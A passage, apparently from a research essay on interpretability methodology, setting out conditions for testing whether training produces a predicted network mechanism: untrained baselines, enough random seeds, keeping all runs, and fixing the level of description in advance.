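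An untrained network is another useful comparison. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which popular interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks whose weights were still random. If a method finds the predicted mechanism before training, finding it afterwards is not evidence that training produced it.

Finally, the prediction has to hold across seeds, which take the place of Orzack and Sober's individual animals. If all 20 seeds match, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 14%. With 60 seeds, the limit falls to about 5%. These figures are valid only if the researchers keep every run, including the bad ones.

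Agreement also depends on the level of description. Biderman and colleagues report that the general form of a circuit tends to be stable across models while the neurons in it change. In modular addition, the shape of the first-layer pattern was nearly the same from run to run, but the frequencies varied. A researcher who chose the level after seeing the results could make the same networks pass or fail.

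No study in the table meets all of these conditions. The modular addition studies used many seeds and many values of n but did not derive their predictions from the objective. The regression study had clear optima and a rival that included the amount of training, but it fitted three numbers to the networks' behaviour. Training enough networks is feasible, at least if they are small. Fifty tasks with 20 seeds each would take 1,000 training runs, and Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to study grid cells alone. Deriving fifty constrained optima would be much more work.
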